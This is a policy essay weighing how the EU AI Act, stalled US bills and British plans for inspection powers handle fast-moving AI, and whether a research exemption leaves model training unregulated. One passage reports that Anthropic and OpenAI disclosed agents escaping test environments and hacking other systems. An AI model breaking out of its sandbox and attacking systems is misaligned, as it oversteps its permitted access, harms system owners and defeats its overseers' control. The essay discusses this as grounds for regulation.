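The usual objection to legislation is that it is too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers.

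The EU AI Act gives him some support. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers over those models began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

A power to inspect goes out of date more slowly than a list of required tests, because the Commission can ask for information about whatever a company is building this year. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

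The problem may be the law's scope rather than its pace. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach, as The Next Web (October 2026) reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Act covers a model once a company sells it, but not while the company is training it and perhaps losing control of it. Several of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened at that earlier stage, so a regulator that can act only at release would have been too late for them.

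The United States has bills but no comparable law. Stanton reports that legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass something, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not start until 18 months after it passed. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, which would let quicker legislatures act without waiting for Congress.

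British ministers have sent mixed signals about AI legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go. In a speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. He said that during the Industrial Revolution, Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833 with four inspectors. This is a good argument for building expertise, but those inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills.

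The government may want something similar. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause is compatible with what Reynolds said in December, because a minister could inspect a company without requiring it to submit every model before release. If Parliament passes the clause, it would considerably narrow the largest gap in the British system.

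Ministers prefer to wait for other countries before introducing a dedicated AI law. They hope to agree common safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November Burnham asked nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Countries can easily sign up to a principle that broad, and the Bletchley summit already produced one agreement without enforcement.

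In a 2015 article, Ahuja also worried that technology outruns the rules, and she called for clear law on liability in particular. The EU has gone backwards on liability in at least one respect. Kraus notes that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in the first half of 2025. Ahuja has no known view on that decision, the Act or any of the bills.

Reynolds is right that a medium-sized country takes a risk by acting alone. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and the Ada Lovelace Institute made the same point about a market of nearly 70 million people. The EU's experience supports Byrne's argument only a little, because its market is several times larger and its Act does not make companies wait for approval before release. A narrower British law, with a right to inspect and a duty to report serious incidents, would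 give companies much less reason to leave than the duty Reynolds rejected.
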